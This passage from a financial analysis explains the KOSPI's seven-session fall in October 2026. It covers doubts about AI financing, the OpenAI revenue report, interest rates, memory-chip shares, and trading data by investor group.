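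In the last row, lenders are worried about AI companies in particular and want a much higher rate for the risk. At that rate the data center loses money, so the company doesn't build it and nobody orders memory for it. A company that has already borrowed at a fixed rate doesn't pay the higher rate until it has to refinance. Higher rates therefore threaten future orders more than current ones, and Samsung and SK hynix were expanding their factories to meet those future orders.

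Higher yields also make distant profits less valuable today. An investor who wants 4.75% a year would pay $62.90 for $100 due in ten years. At 5.35%, the same investor would pay $59.40, almost 6% less. But higher yields affect companies of every kind, so they cannot explain why memory makers fell so much more than others.

### OpenAI's revenue

On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors its annualized revenue (the current pace of sales extended over a full year) was approaching $50 billion. Two months earlier the press had widely reported a figure of $68 billion, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). The Nasdaq was already down before the Financial Times report, then fell faster and closed 1.25% lower, its worst day since mid-August.

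The number was lower because it measured revenue differently, not because OpenAI's sales had shrunk. A person familiar with its finances said the $68 billion had included the gross revenue of OpenAI's partners, to make it comparable with its rival Anthropic's figures. The $50 billion was net revenue. If a partner sells $100 of access to OpenAI's models and passes on $30, OpenAI's revenue is $100 by the first method and $30 by the second. Customers use the same computing power either way, and the servers need the same amount of memory. OpenAI also told the investors that its annualized revenue had grown 77% in the third quarter.

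The report mattered more for OpenAI's ability to pay. OpenAI expected to spend over $25 billion on training models in 2026 alone. Anyone who had counted the $68 billion as income available for computing contracts now had to lower that estimate by more than a quarter.

OpenAI's suppliers had also become involved in its financing. Broadcom was in early talks to raise $50 billion of debt to help OpenAI pay for custom chips. NVIDIA, which owns shares in OpenAI, was reportedly considering guarantees for $250 billion of data-center financing (郑, 2026, *OpenAI被曝年化收入不及预期，多只美股半导体股集体下挫*). If a customer runs short of money, a supplier that has guaranteed its financing can lose money on the guarantee as well as orders. OpenAI had ruled out listing its shares in 2026 after safety incidents with its models, which closed off one large source of cash. It had also suspended some training and other work on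 its most advanced models.

The Financial Times report cannot have caused the first three Korean falls, from 6 to 8 October, because it appeared after the Seoul market closed on 8 October. The next day was a public holiday in South Korea, so Korean investors could not respond until Monday 12 October. During that long weekend, Firmus, an Australian data-center company backed by NVIDIA, withdrew its planned share sale because too few investors would buy at the prices offered. *‘They are in a casino’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites Bloomberg for this. Firmus was a small case, but investors had actually refused to buy shares in a data-center business, while most of the month's other bad news consisted of estimates and opinions.

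### Hock Tan's warning

That Monday, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told a conference in Singapore that capital might be a bigger constraint on AI than shortages of chips, memory or electricity. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, who shared the stage, also worried about the rising cost of capital and said that in the longer run people want to see a return on their investment, according to 金融界's *英特尔、博通CEO警告算力基础设施需求仍将超过供应，资金获取能力或成AI热潮主要制约* (2026).

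Bloomberg also reported a sharper remark by Hock Tan, who said that many investors had "no clue what they are investing in" and compared them to people in a casino. MarketWatch's *Was Broadcom CEO bullish or bearish on AI?* (2026) describes a dispute over what he meant. In the Hong Kong Economic Journal's version, the gamblers were investors who sell on short-term figures such as OpenAI's annualized revenue, which would make the remark a criticism of the selloff. Rich Privorotsky, a trader at Goldman Sachs, said people had taken the remark "wildly out of context", since both executives had described demand as exceptionally strong. According to 龙's *英特尔和博通CEO同日警告*, Hock Tan expected computing power to remain scarce until 2029 or even 2030.

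His warning about capital does not depend on how one reads the casino remark, and it fits Broadcom's own actions. Broadcom had to help a customer raise $50 billion, so it knew the customer would struggle to raise that much alone.

Two other comments were probably worse for Samsung and SK hynix. Hock Tan thought the memory shortage might be over in a year, while the wafer shortage might not ease until 2028 or 2029, according to 郑 (2026), in *博通、英特尔CEO警告资金成为AI扩张瓶颈，美股多只半导体股下跌*. Lip-Bu Tan expected growth in memory to slow before growth in other AI chips, according to 박 (2026), in *브로드컴 CEO "AI 성장 걸림돌은 반도체 아닌 자본*. In that case, memory prices could fall even while data-center construction continued. SK hynix, however, expected the memory shortage to last until 2030. Neither side was neutral, because Broadcom's customers buy a lot of memory and would like it to be cheaper, while SK hynix sells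 it.

Memory shares fell more than most others in New York that night. SK hynix's American-listed shares lost 4.0%, Micron 3.9% and SanDisk 6.0%, compared with 1.3% for NVIDIA and 1.9% for Broadcom. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell 2.7%.

### CXMT's progress and Samsung's record

CXMT may also have contributed to those losses. Chipmakers slumped after reports of the company's rapid technical progress, according to Yonhap's *Seoul shares dip over 5% on tech sell-off* (2026). Such progress would add supply and hurt Korean profits, even if AI demand held up.

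The pattern of losses suggests that CXMT was not the main reason. CXMT makes DRAM and competes directly with Micron, but SanDisk, which makes flash memory, fell further than Micron, and Seagate, which makes hard drives, fell almost as much. All three companies sell memory or storage to data centers, so a general worry about data-center spending or Hock Tan's forecast fits the losses better. Investors may also have sold the whole group without thinking much about which companies compete with each other. In any case, CXMT still had to build factories before better technology could add much to world supply.

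Shares fell much further in Seoul on Tuesday 13 October. The KOSPI opened 3.1% lower and closed 5.46% lower. SK hynix fell 10.1% and Samsung 7.4%, while the carmaker Hyundai Motor lost only 1.6%. SK hynix's American-listed shares had already had a full trading day to respond to the Singapore conference and had lost only 4%. The two share prices do not always move together, but the gap suggests that more than half of Tuesday's fall in SK hynix came from selling in Korea. Han Ji-young, the Kiwoom Securities analyst, cited OpenAI's revenue and the end of the chipmakers' share buybacks. In New York that night, the Philadelphia index slipped just 0.23%, its fifth fall in a row, according to Yonhap's *Seoul shares start higher despite Wall Street losses, AI concerns* (2026).

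Samsung's preliminary third-quarter profit was a record, but it failed to lift the shares, just as in July. They fell from 272,000 won at the close on 6 October to 232,000 won a week later. A quarterly profit mostly reflects prices and orders that customers have already agreed to, so investors could not use it to judge whether those customers would still be able to borrow in 2027.

### The inflation report and the night of 14 October

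American consumer prices rose 3.7% in the year to September, up from 3.4% in the year to August and above the 3.6% economists had expected. Energy caused much of the increase. Gasoline rose 9.1% in one month, and energy prices overall rose 20.4% over the year. Without food and energy, inflation was 2.6%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026).

The figures came out on the evening of Wednesday 14 October, Seoul time. The ten-year yield jumped from below 5.17% to above 5.32%, then lost much of that gain. Traders put the chance of another Federal Reserve rate rise two weeks later at almost 35%, up from 22% the day before, according to AP's *US stocks drop to their worst day since July as inflation worsens* (2026). Korean reports the next day stressed that the yield had passed 5.3%, but it had been higher a week earlier.

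The S&P 500 lost 1.1% and the Nasdaq 1.9%. Shares in companies that build or equip AI data centers fell much more, Lee reported. The table compares that day with the day of the OpenAI report.

| Company | What it does | 8 October | 14 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Rents out AI computing power | −8% | −15.46% |
| Dell | Makes AI servers | – | −11.27% |
| Nebius | Rents out AI computing power | – | −10.08% |
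| Oracle | Builds data centers, partly for OpenAI | −5.5% | −8.83% |
| AMD | Designs processors | −3.9% | −5.7% |
| NVIDIA | Designs AI processors | −2.9% | −3.2% |
| Broadcom | Designs custom AI chips | −4.4% | −3.1% |

CoreWeave had its worst day since February. It and Oracle, which both need outside money to build, fell further on both days than the chip designers that supply them. Investors were apparently selling the companies most likely to have trouble borrowing. Shares in smaller American companies, many of which also depend on loans, fell 1.9% on 14 October, while the Dow Jones index of large, established companies fell 0.1%. Dell's fall was an especially bad sign for Korea because every AI server Dell sells contains memory.

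The inflation report by itself was too small a surprise to justify such losses. In the data-center example, an extra 0.15 percentage points of interest reduces what is left for the owners by 4%, and part of that increase on 14 October was temporary. More likely, investors reacted so strongly to the report because they had already spent a week worrying about whether AI companies could raise enough money. Doubts about AI financing fit the timing better than any other explanation. The American chip selloff accelerated with the OpenAI report, continued after the Singapore conference and was worst among heavy borrowers on 14 October. But none of that week's main news involved a large customer canceling memory orders.

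The inflation report can explain at most part of the KOSPI's fall on the last day. Before the figures came out, the index had already lost 995 of the 1,450 points, or 69%, that it would lose by the close on 15 October. US stocks had also fallen less. The Nasdaq lost 2.5% from Monday to Wednesday, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026), while the KOSPI lost 5.9% on Tuesday and Wednesday alone. Part of the difference came from memory chipmakers' large weight in the KOSPI. The gap between SK hynix's losses in New York and in Seoul suggests that heavy selling within Korea also contributed.

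## Seven falling sessions, 6 to 15 October, and the worst week since 2008

On Friday 2 October the KOSPI closed above 7,000 for the first time in five sessions (Jun, 2026, *KOSPI rebounds to close above 7,000 for 1st time in 5 sessions*). It then fell for seven sessions in a row, and each of the first five falls was larger than the one before. Over the seven sessions the index lost 20.7%, Samsung 23.9% and SK hynix 31.5%.

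| Date | KOSPI | Change | Samsung (won) | Change | SK hynix (won) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 2 Oct | 7,003.74 | +0.46% | 276,000 | −0.18% | 1,841,000 | +0.44% |
| Tue 6 Oct | 6,941.39 | −0.89% | 272,000 | −1.45% | 1,773,000 | −3.69% |
| Wed 7 Oct | 6,803.90 | −1.98% | 268,500 | −1.29% | 1,723,000 | −2.82% |
| Thu 8 Oct | 6,625.93 | −2.62% | 262,000 | −2.42% | 1,681,000 | −2.44% |
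| Mon 12 Oct | 6,384.24 | −3.65% | 250,500 | −4.39% | 1,605,000 | −4.52% |
| Tue 13 Oct | 6,035.35 | −5.46% | 232,000 | −7.39% | 1,443,000 | −10.09% |
| Wed 14 Oct | 6,008.81 | −0.44% | 232,000 | 0.00% | 1,419,000 | −1.66% |
| Thu 15 Oct | 5,554.22 | −7.57% | 210,000 | −9.48% | 1,262,000 | −11.06% |
| Fri 16 Oct | 5,668.05 | +2.05% | 215,500 | +2.62% | 1,272,000 | +0.79% |

The market was closed on Monday 5 October for National Foundation Day and on Friday 9 October for Hangeul Day. Press figures conflict on Samsung's share price on 14 October. Jun (2026) reports in *KOSPI falls for 6th session, barely holds above 6,000* that the shares rose 0.65% that day. But they fell 9.48% to 210,000 won the next day, so they must have closed at 232,000 won on the 14th, unchanged from the 13th.

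### The first six sessions

The slide began as a broad selloff rather than a chip crash. Park (2026) reported in *Seoul stocks fall as foreign profit-taking, Samsung earnings caution weigh* that foreign investors sold shares of all kinds on 7 October, although the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq had closed at record highs the night before. Samsung rose more than 2% early that day and then lost the whole gain.

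The next day Samsung reported a preliminary third-quarter operating profit of 107 trillion won. This beat analysts' forecasts, but investors sold on the good news, according to 윤 (2026), in *외인·기관 '4조' 던진 코스피, 6600선 붕괴*. Other companies' shares fell the most. SK Square fell 8.1% and the construction and trading company Samsung C&T 5.5%. The defense manufacturer Hanwha Aerospace, which has nothing to do with memory chips, fell 8.3%, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul shares down for 3rd day amid inflation worries* (2026).

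After the long weekend, the KOSPI had its worst day since 2 September and the Kosdaq fell 4.83%, its worst day since 29 July, according to *코스피, 삼전 역대급 실적에도 3.7% 급락…코스닥도 4.8%↓* (김, 2026).

On Tuesday 13 October the KOSPI fell as low as 5,911.11, 38 points above the level that would have triggered the circuit breaker and halted all trading on the main board, then recovered to close just above 6,000. The exchange used a sell-side sidecar on the main board for the first time since August, according to The Korea Daily's *KOSPI — Plunges 5.46% to Barely Defend the 6,000 Mark* (2026).

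Bargain hunters lifted the index 2.6% on Wednesday, to 6,190.65. ASML, the maker of EUV machines, published its results that afternoon, Seoul time. It raised its annual sales forecast by only 1.1% at the midpoint, and its shares had already risen more than 84% in a year. By about 2:50 p.m. the KOSPI had lost its entire gain, and it dipped below 6,000 again before the close, according to 성 (2026), in *ASML 실적에 반도체株 '급커브'⋯'약보합' 코스피 반등 실패*. One supplier's cautious forecast probably had such a large effect because so many people had bought that morning hoping for a quick rebound and were ready to sell as soon as it faltered.

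### 15 October by the clock

By Thursday morning, investors in Seoul had learned of the American inflation report and CoreWeave's 15% overnight fall. Lee puts the main board's 27th sell-side sidecar of the year at 9:07 a.m., seven minutes after the opening, and the Kosdaq's at 9:12. The first came almost as early as the rules allow.

Prices kept falling for the next three hours, but much more slowly. The Kosdaq was the first to be down 8%, and the exchange halted it at 12:23 p.m. and the main board at 12:38. In the crash of 8 June, the main board's circuit breaker had taken effect three minutes after the opening. This time, investors had the whole morning to decide whether to buy.

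The timing of the halt also explains why some reports give the KOSPI's fall as 8% and others as 7.57%. The trigger was 5,528.11, 8% below Wednesday's close. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge 8 pct, triggering consecutive circuit breakers* (2026) gives the index as 5,527.12 at 12:52 p.m., down 8.02%. Trading had been suspended for 14 minutes by then, so this was the index's level when the halt began. After the halt the index regained 27 points and closed at 5,554.22, down 7.57% for the day.

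Samsung and SK hynix, down 9.7% and 11.35% during the halt, also closed slightly above those levels. The circuit breaker may not have stopped the fall, because the KOSPI had also recovered late in the session on 13 October without one, and on 15 October Korean institutions and individuals were buying shares they considered cheap.

The losses in other large companies varied a great deal.

| Company | Main business | Change on 15 October |
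|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Electronic components | −15.36% |
| SK hynix | Memory chips | −11.06% |
| SK Square | Holding company, owns about a fifth of SK hynix | −10.21% |
| Samsung Electronics | Memory chips, phones, appliances | −9.48% |
| Hyundai Motor | Cars | −5.74% |
| LG Energy Solution | Batteries | −4.62% |

The usual figure for the market value lost that day is nearly 400 trillion won. Lee also reports a loss of more than 1,100 trillion won over the seven sessions, which allows a rough check. If a 7.57% fall erased less than 400 trillion won, the main board was worth less than about 5,280 trillion on Wednesday evening. If a 20.7% fall erased more than 1,100 trillion, it was worth more than about 5,310 trillion on 2 October, and so more than about 4,560 trillion on Wednesday. The market was therefore worth around 5,000 trillion won before Thursday's crash and lost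 between about 345 and 400 trillion.

### Which companies caused the fall

To split the day's loss among companies, we need their weights at Wednesday's close. SK hynix had about 713 million shares after the cancellation it announced in January, not counting any issued since. At 1,419,000 won each, they were worth about 1,010 trillion won, or 20% of a market worth 5,000 trillion. Samsung's weight was between 25% and 29% in June. If it was 28% on Wednesday, the two companies together made up 48% of the market, which fits the press figure of roughly half.

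Multiplying each weight by the share's return gives its contribution in percentage points:

- Samsung: 0.28 × (−9.48) = −2.65
- SK hynix: 0.20 × (−11.06) = −2.21
- Both together: −4.87
- All other companies: −7.57 − (−4.87) = −2.70

The other companies made up 52% of the index, so they fell 5.2% on average (2.70 ÷ 0.52). The two chipmakers caused 64% of the day's fall, or about 292 of the 455 points. The estimate does not depend much on the assumed weights. The other companies' average loss would be 5.4% if Samsung's weight was 26%, and 5.0% if it was 30%.

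The rest of the market fell about half as much as the chipmakers, as it had on 28 July, the worst day of the summer, when the chipmakers lost about 14% and the other companies about 7.4%.

The same calculation works for the other sessions if we adjust the weights for price changes.

| Session | KOSPI change | Samsung and SK hynix (points of %) | Other companies (points of %) | Average change of other companies |
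|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Oct | −0.89% | −1.24 | +0.35 | +0.7% |
| 7 Oct | −1.98% | −0.98 | −1.00 | −2.0% |
| 8 Oct | −2.62% | −1.22 | −1.40 | −2.8% |
| 12 Oct | −3.65% | −2.23 | −1.42 | −2.8% |
| 13 Oct | −5.46% | −4.25 | −1.21 | −2.4% |
| 14 Oct | −0.44% | −0.34 | −0.10 | −0.2% |
| 15 Oct | −7.57% | −4.87 | −2.70 | −5.2% |
| 16 Oct | +2.05% | +0.87 | +1.18 | +2.2% |

Doubts about AI explain the falls on some of these days much better than on others. On 13 October, after the Singapore conference and the reports about CXMT, chipmakers' shares accounted for more than three-quarters of the fall. On 7 and 8 October, the rest of the market fell at least as much as the chipmakers, which suggests that investors were selling Korean shares in general.

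On 15 October, both the chipmakers and the rest of the market fell more than on any other day of the slide. Hyundai Motor lost almost four times as much as on the 13th. Higher interest rates and the need to raise cash after a week of losses are better reasons to sell a carmaker than more expensive loans for American data centers.

Samsung and SK hynix accounted for about two-thirds of the fall over the seven sessions, but the other companies still lost about 14% on average.

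### How much of the fall was Korean

American investors sold far less on the same news about OpenAI, interest rates and memory. Because of the time difference, each American session is best compared with the Korean session that follows it. The Nasdaq lost 2.5% from 12 to 14 October, while the KOSPI lost 13.0%, about five times as much, from 13 to 15 October.

The Nasdaq contains many companies that do not make chips, so the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index is a better comparison for the two chipmakers. It lost 2.9% over 12 and 13 October. In the following Korean sessions, SK hynix lost 11.6% and Samsung 7.4%.

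Perhaps Korea fell so much only because chips make up so much of its index. A rough test is to give American price moves Korean weights. On 14 October AMD fell 5.7%, more than NVIDIA or Broadcom, and the S&P 500 fell 1.1%. If Samsung and SK hynix had fallen as much as AMD the next day, and everything else as much as the S&P 500, the KOSPI would have lost

0.48 × 5.7 + 0.52 × 1.1 = 3.3%

It lost 7.57%, so concentration in chips would explain less than half of the day's fall. The test is a little unfair to Korea, because memory shares had fallen more than processor shares earlier in the week, and a memory maker's profits swing more than AMD's. But memory prices cannot explain why the other Korean companies also fell almost five times as much as the S&P 500.

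When the Korean market opens, its prices already reflect most of what happened overnight, and the index's later moves happen while New York is closed. For the five sessions from 7 to 14 October, the table splits each session's change into the move at the open and the move after it.

| Session | Previous close to opening (index points) | Opening to close (index points) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 Oct | −77.1 | −60.3 |
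| 8 Oct | +4.8 | −182.8 |
| 12 Oct | −47.8 | −193.9 |
| 13 Oct | −198.2 | −150.7 |
| 14 Oct | +26.7 | −53.3 |
| Total | −291.6 | −641.0 |

About 69% of the loss came during Korean trading hours. On 6 October, the index opened higher and then fell. The clearest example was Monday the 12th, when Korean investors had had three days to consider the report on OpenAI's revenue. The index opened only 0.72% lower, then lost another 2.9% during the day.

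Some news, such as ASML's results, arrives while Seoul is trading, and investors may need a few hours to react to morning news. So not all of the 69% was Korean in origin. Still, local analysts took a similar view at the time. Han Ji-young of Kiwoom Securities said the causes of the 12 October fall had to be found in Korea itself, according to 성 (2026), in *수급 부담에 반도체株 '와르르'⋯코스피 3.6% 빠졌다*. In the same article, Lee Kyung-min of Daishin Securities pointed to the end of the companies' share buybacks, which had supported prices.

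### Was it the worst week since October 2008?

The rebound on Friday 16 October reduced the week's loss. The night before, American producer prices were reported far above forecasts. But NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed worries about CoreWeave's finances, and American chip shares recovered. During the Korean session, the Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, declined to say what the Fed would decide at its remaining meetings that year, which relieved investors who had expected a harsher tone. The KOSPI touched 5,800, then lost more than half of its gain, according to 성 (2026), in *'7거래일' 연속 하락 끊어냈다⋯코스피 2%대 '반등'*. SK hynix rose just 0.79%.

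Because of the holiday on 9 October, the week's change runs from Thursday 8 October:

(5,668.05 − 6,625.93) ÷ 6,625.93 = −14.46%

金融界's *韩股本周累跌14.46%，创2008年10月以来最大周跌幅* (2026) also gives the weekly fall as 14.46%, the largest since October 2008. The loss had been 16.2% at Thursday's close. EconoTimes' *KOSPI’s Week-to-Date Loss Reaches 15.5%* (2026) gives a smaller figure, 15.5%, which does not match the closing levels.

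The table compares the week with the worst weeks of 2008 and 2020 and with several from the summer of 2026. For two of the July weeks, the starting or final level is calculated backward from the next session's percentage change.

| Week | Previous week's close | Final close | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 October 2008 | 1,180.67 | 938.75 | −20.5% |
| 9–13 March 2020 | 2,040.22 | 1,771.44 | −13.2% |
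| 16–20 March 2020 | 1,771.44 | 1,566.15 | −11.6% |
| 8–12 June 2026 | 8,160.59 | 8,123.62 | −0.5% |
| 22–26 June 2026 | 9,052.42 | 8,411.21 | −7.1% |
| 13–17 July 2026 | about 7,476 | about 6,820 | −8.8% |
| 27–31 July 2026 | about 6,700 | 6,595.45 | about −1.5% |
| 12–16 October 2026 | 6,625.93 | 5,668.05 | −14.5% |

The October 2026 week was worse than either week of the pandemic crash or any of these summer weeks. The KOSPI fell a combined 11.1% over the two weeks between 26 June and 10 July, which are missing from the table.

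The claim is harder to confirm against March 2026, when the KOSPI lost 18.4% in the first two sessions of the month. It holds only if the index had recovered to at least 5,342 by Friday 6 March, about 5% above Wednesday's close. Such a rebound would not have been unusual in 2026, and the claim is probably right, but it depends as much on which days fall in the same week as on the size of the selling.

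By the Thursday of the last week of July, the KOSPI had lost about 16%, the same as by the Thursday of the October week, but it rose 17.91% on the Friday and nearly erased the loss. The week of 8 June also began with a circuit breaker, but a 4% gain on its last day left the index at 8,123.62, almost where it had started, according to 임 (2026), in *코스피, 상승폭 줄여도 8100선 지켰다"…외국인·기관 각각 2조씩 순매수*.

The index fell less on 15 October than on at least five other days in 2026, including 28 July and 4 March. October stood out because the index did not rebound strongly. In the summer, people who bought after a crash often made money within days. Anyone who bought at the close on any day from 6 to 14 October was losing money by the 15th, and Friday's small gain recovered only a little of that loss.

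Han called a plunge of this size over seven sessions historically unusual and thought a technical rebound had become much more likely, according to 성 (2026), in *코스피, 美 물가 악재 딛고 '강세' 반등⋯'5680선' 회복*. Han also warned investors to prepare for a worse outcome, in which panic selling and brokers' forced sales drove prices down again.

### How 2008 and other crises compare

The trouble in October 2008 began in the banking system. After the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed that September, banks around the world stopped lending to each other. Korean banks had relied heavily on short-term dollar loans and struggled to renew them. Foreign investors sold Korean shares to raise cash, and the won lost about 15% against the dollar between the end of September and 24 October.

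The won got slightly stronger in October 2026. A dollar cost 1,350.6 won on 2 October and 1,338.3 won on 14 October, after six days of falling share prices. If Korean banks had been short of dollars, or foreigners had been pulling all their money out of the country at any price, the won should have fallen sharply.

Company profits were also very different. Samsung made an operating loss in the last quarter of 2008, when demand for electronics collapsed, but in October 2026 it had just announced the highest profit in its history. Investors in 2026 were selling companies whose business might shrink in a year or two, whereas in 2008 it was already shrinking. The 2026 selloff could therefore more easily have been too large or too small.

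Lee Kyung-min compared the whole decline since June with seven earlier crises, including the 1987 stock market crash, the 1997 Asian financial crisis, the end of the dot-com boom in 2000 and the 2008 crisis. The median fall in those crises was 43.7%. He put the fall from the June peak of 9,385 at 40.4%, although the close on 15 October makes it 40.8%, which makes little difference to his comparison. His figure matches the close of 5,593.56 on 30 July, so he may have reused it from the summer or taken it from an index level during Thursday's session.

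To match the median, the KOSPI would have had to drop another 4.9%, to about 5,284. But a median of seven cases is a poor guide to where a fall should end, since three of the seven went further. Measured between closing levels, the index fell 54.5% over just under a year ending in October 2008, compared with 39.1% in less than four months in 2026.

The recent rally had been so large that many investors still had a profit after these losses. On 15 October 2026 the KOSPI was 32% above its close at the end of 2025, whereas in October 2008 it had fallen back to levels it had first passed many years before.

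## Who sold in October, and why so few could buy

Foreign investors began selling Korean shares before the October slide and kept selling throughout it. According to Jun, 14 October was their seventh straight session of net selling, so the run started on 2 October, a day when the KOSPI rose. The table shows each group's net purchases of main-board shares in trillions of won, with a minus sign for net selling.

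| Date | KOSPI | Foreigners | Institutions | Individuals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Oct | −0.89% | −1.77 | +0.03 | +0.72 | +1.01 |
| 8 Oct | −2.62% | −1.99 | −1.67 | +2.90 | +0.75 |
| 12 Oct | −3.65% | −2.02 | −0.11 | +1.47 | +0.66 |
| 13 Oct | −5.46% | −4.51 | +1.69 | +2.23 | +0.60 |
| 15 Oct | −7.57% | −3.62 | +1.69 | +1.29 | +0.64 |
| 16 Oct | +2.05% | +0.34 | −0.68 | −0.49 | +0.83 |

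The last column is the amount that makes each row add up to zero. It should consist almost entirely of trading by companies, including buybacks of their own shares. *코스피, 3%대 상승 '5500선' 탈환⋯외인·기관 '쌍끌이' 매수* (성, 2026) lists companies' purchases separately for 3 December, and with these included, the four groups add up to almost exactly zero.

Foreigners probably sold only about 0.4 trillion won net on 7 October. *'검은 화요일' 코스피 6000선 사수⋯SK하이닉스 10% 급락* (윤, 2026) puts their net sales at an average of 2.13 trillion won a day over the five sessions to 13 October, and the other four days account for nearly all of the five-day total. Late in the session on 14 October, individuals were net sellers too, according to *외국인이 또..." 코스피 장중 또 6000선 깼다* (강, 2026).

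On the five falling days in the table, foreigners sold 13.9 trillion won of shares. Individuals bought 62% of that, companies 26% and Korean institutions only 12%. The institutions worsened the selloff on 8 October by selling almost as much as the foreigners did.

Foreigners were already selling heavily before October. David Chung, who runs the Seoul investment firm Redpoint Partners, told Lee that they had sold a net 200 trillion won (about $149 billion) of Korean shares in 2026. That is about 1 trillion won per trading day, about the same pace as in September, when the index rose slightly. The pace doubled in early October. Chung said the index had gained about 60% for the year despite the selling. That fits its level in early October, but by the close on 16 October the gain had fallen to 34.5%. He thought the important variable was who was willing and able to buy the shares foreigners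 sold.

### Why foreigners were selling

Fund rules explain the selling in the first half of the year much better than the selling in October. As Korean shares rose, funds that keep their country weights close to an index's had to rebalance, and funds that limit their holdings in one company had to sell too. In October the shares were falling, so a fund with 5% of its money in SK hynix on 2 October would have had about 3.5% there by 15 October if its other holdings kept their value, and a limit on single holdings would not have stopped it from buying more.

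An index fund also has to sell when its own investors withdraw money. If they take out a tenth, it sells about a tenth of every holding, whatever its managers think of memory prices. Lee Kyung-min of Daishin Securities guessed that something similar was happening, 윤 reported, with high interest rates drawing global money out of emerging-market shares, which usually include Korea's, and into bonds. But he added that foreigners had kept selling even after American bond yields fell.

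Foreigners' purchases of smaller technology shares on the Kosdaq don't fit a general withdrawal from Korea either. They bought a net 532 billion won on 6, 8, 13 and 15 October combined, and sold only 27 billion on the 12th. These sums are small compared with their main-board sales, though, and many global index funds own few Kosdaq companies.

Korean shares are also easy to sell in large amounts, which matters to a fund that needs cash quickly. Investors traded 26.79 trillion won (about $20 billion) of main-board shares on 13 October, according to Yonhap. Foreigners' net sales equalled 17% of that. They could therefore sell billions of dollars of shares in a day, but this doesn't prove that they chose Korea for that reason.

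Currency has the weakest support of the usual explanations. Foreigners often sell when they expect the won to fall, because a weaker won reduces the dollar value of their shares. On 12 October, however, the dollar fell to its lowest level against the won in two years as exporters sold dollars, according to 서울신문's *코스피 6300선 급락, 환율 2년 만에 최저… ‘예측불허’ 증권가* (2026). The next day foreigners sold more than on any other day in the table, and the won lost just 0.7%. If the exchange rate influenced them at all, the strong won may have encouraged them to sell, since their Korean profits would convert into more dollars.

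That leaves doubts about memory profits as the best-supported reason for the foreign selling. Foreigners sold in the market that the two chipmakers dominate, and they sold the most on 13 October, when chip shares accounted for most of the index's fall.

### The National Pension Service

Lee writes that South Korea's public pension fund, the National Pension Service, sold too few Korean shares near the peak and had limited room to buy in October. A pension fund normally sets a range for each kind of asset, as a percentage of its total money. It sells shares when they grow beyond the range and can buy more when they fall below it. The service had widened its range for Korean shares during the rally in the first half of 2026.

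A fund could still have too many Korean shares after the index had fallen 39%, because the index had risen so far before that. For example, a hypothetical fund worth 1,000 might have had 150 of that in Korean shares at the end of 2025, made no trades since, and seen no change in the value of its other assets.

| Date | Korean shares | Whole fund | Korean share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 150 | 1,000 | 15.0% |
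| 22 June 2026 | 324 | 1,174 | 27.6% |
| 15 October 2026 | 198 | 1,048 | 18.9% |

If this fund wanted to keep 15% in Korean shares, it would still have had a reason to sell on 15 October. It could have bought a little with an upper limit of 20%, and quite a lot with a limit of 25%. The wider range should therefore have given the National Pension Service more freedom to buy than the old one. Its managers may also have held back out of caution. The Korea Daily's *KOSPI crash* (2026) also cites allocation limits as a constraint on local institutions.

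Pension funds and similar institutions bought only a net 145 billion won of shares on 12 October and 51.4 billion on the 13th. The second figure was about 1% of what foreigners sold that day. Other Korean institutions, such as brokerages and asset managers, bought over 30 times as much as the pension group that day. Some of those purchases may have resulted from individuals buying ETFs, because a fund that receives new money has to buy shares or derivatives.

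### The end of the buybacks

Samsung finished a 15 trillion won share buyback on 6 October, the first day of the slide. SK hynix had spent 37 trillion of a planned 40 trillion won by 14 October. Together these purchases equaled about a quarter of what foreigners had sold over the whole year. Companies buying back shares are useful buyers in a crash because they have already decided to spend the money, even if prices might fall further.

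Lee Kyung-min blamed the end of these purchases for part of the fall on 12 October, 성 reported, but the market seems to have lost only some of this support. Everyone outside the three main groups bought 1.01 trillion won of shares on Samsung's last day, 0.75 trillion on 8 October and 0.66 trillion on the 12th. Buying had therefore fallen by about a third, and SK hynix presumably accounted for most of what remained.

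The support from SK hynix seems to have ended about a week after the crash. With 3 trillion won left after 14 October, it could buy about 0.6 trillion a day for five more sessions, through 21 October. The trading figures closely fit this schedule. Those in The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares end higher on institutional buying amid AI investment concerns* (2026) leave net purchases by companies of about 0.55 trillion won on 19 October, and those in The Korea Times' *Seoul stocks rebound over 3% on eased AI spending woes* (2026) leave about 0.54 trillion on 21 October. On 22 October the amount dropped to 0.02 trillion.

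The KOSPI fell 3.52% that day, although foreigners and individuals were both net buyers. According to 윤 (2026), in *삼전닉스 5% 급락⋯'기관 이탈' 코스피 5500선 후퇴*, institutions sold a net 462 billion won, about an eighth of what foreigners had sold on 15 October. With the buybacks apparently over, even this modest selling coincided with a steep fall.

One day is weak evidence, though, and the next day the pattern reversed. On 23 October foreigners sold a net 983 billion won after American chip shares had lost 6.72% overnight. Institutions bought 869 billion won, and the KOSPI rose 0.30%, according to 성 (2026), in *'전약후강' 코스피 '5550선' 강보합 마감⋯반도체株 '반등'*. The buybacks had helped, but institutions were willing to buy without them.

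### What individuals could still afford

Individual investors were still carrying losses from July, which Lee considered one reason they could buy less. One of them, a self-employed man in his forties surnamed An, had invested several hundred million won. At one point in 2026 he was up more than 300 million won, but by 15 October he was losing money. He had wanted to sell two months earlier but held on because most analysts' reports recommended buying (이, 2026, *하루에 수천만원씩 날아갔다”…코스피 8% 폭락에 개미들 '패닉'*).

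However, a lack of money cannot have been the main problem for individuals as a whole. They bought far more than any other group during the slide and still had plenty of cash. Customers had 96.9 trillion won in cash in their brokerage accounts on 15 October, only 4.1% less than on the 6th, according to *코스피 급락에 3000억 강제청산⋯채권 사고 레버리지 베팅도* (장, 2026). That was almost 27 times what foreigners sold on the 15th. The people with cash were not necessarily the ones with losses, though, and nobody puts all their savings into a falling market.

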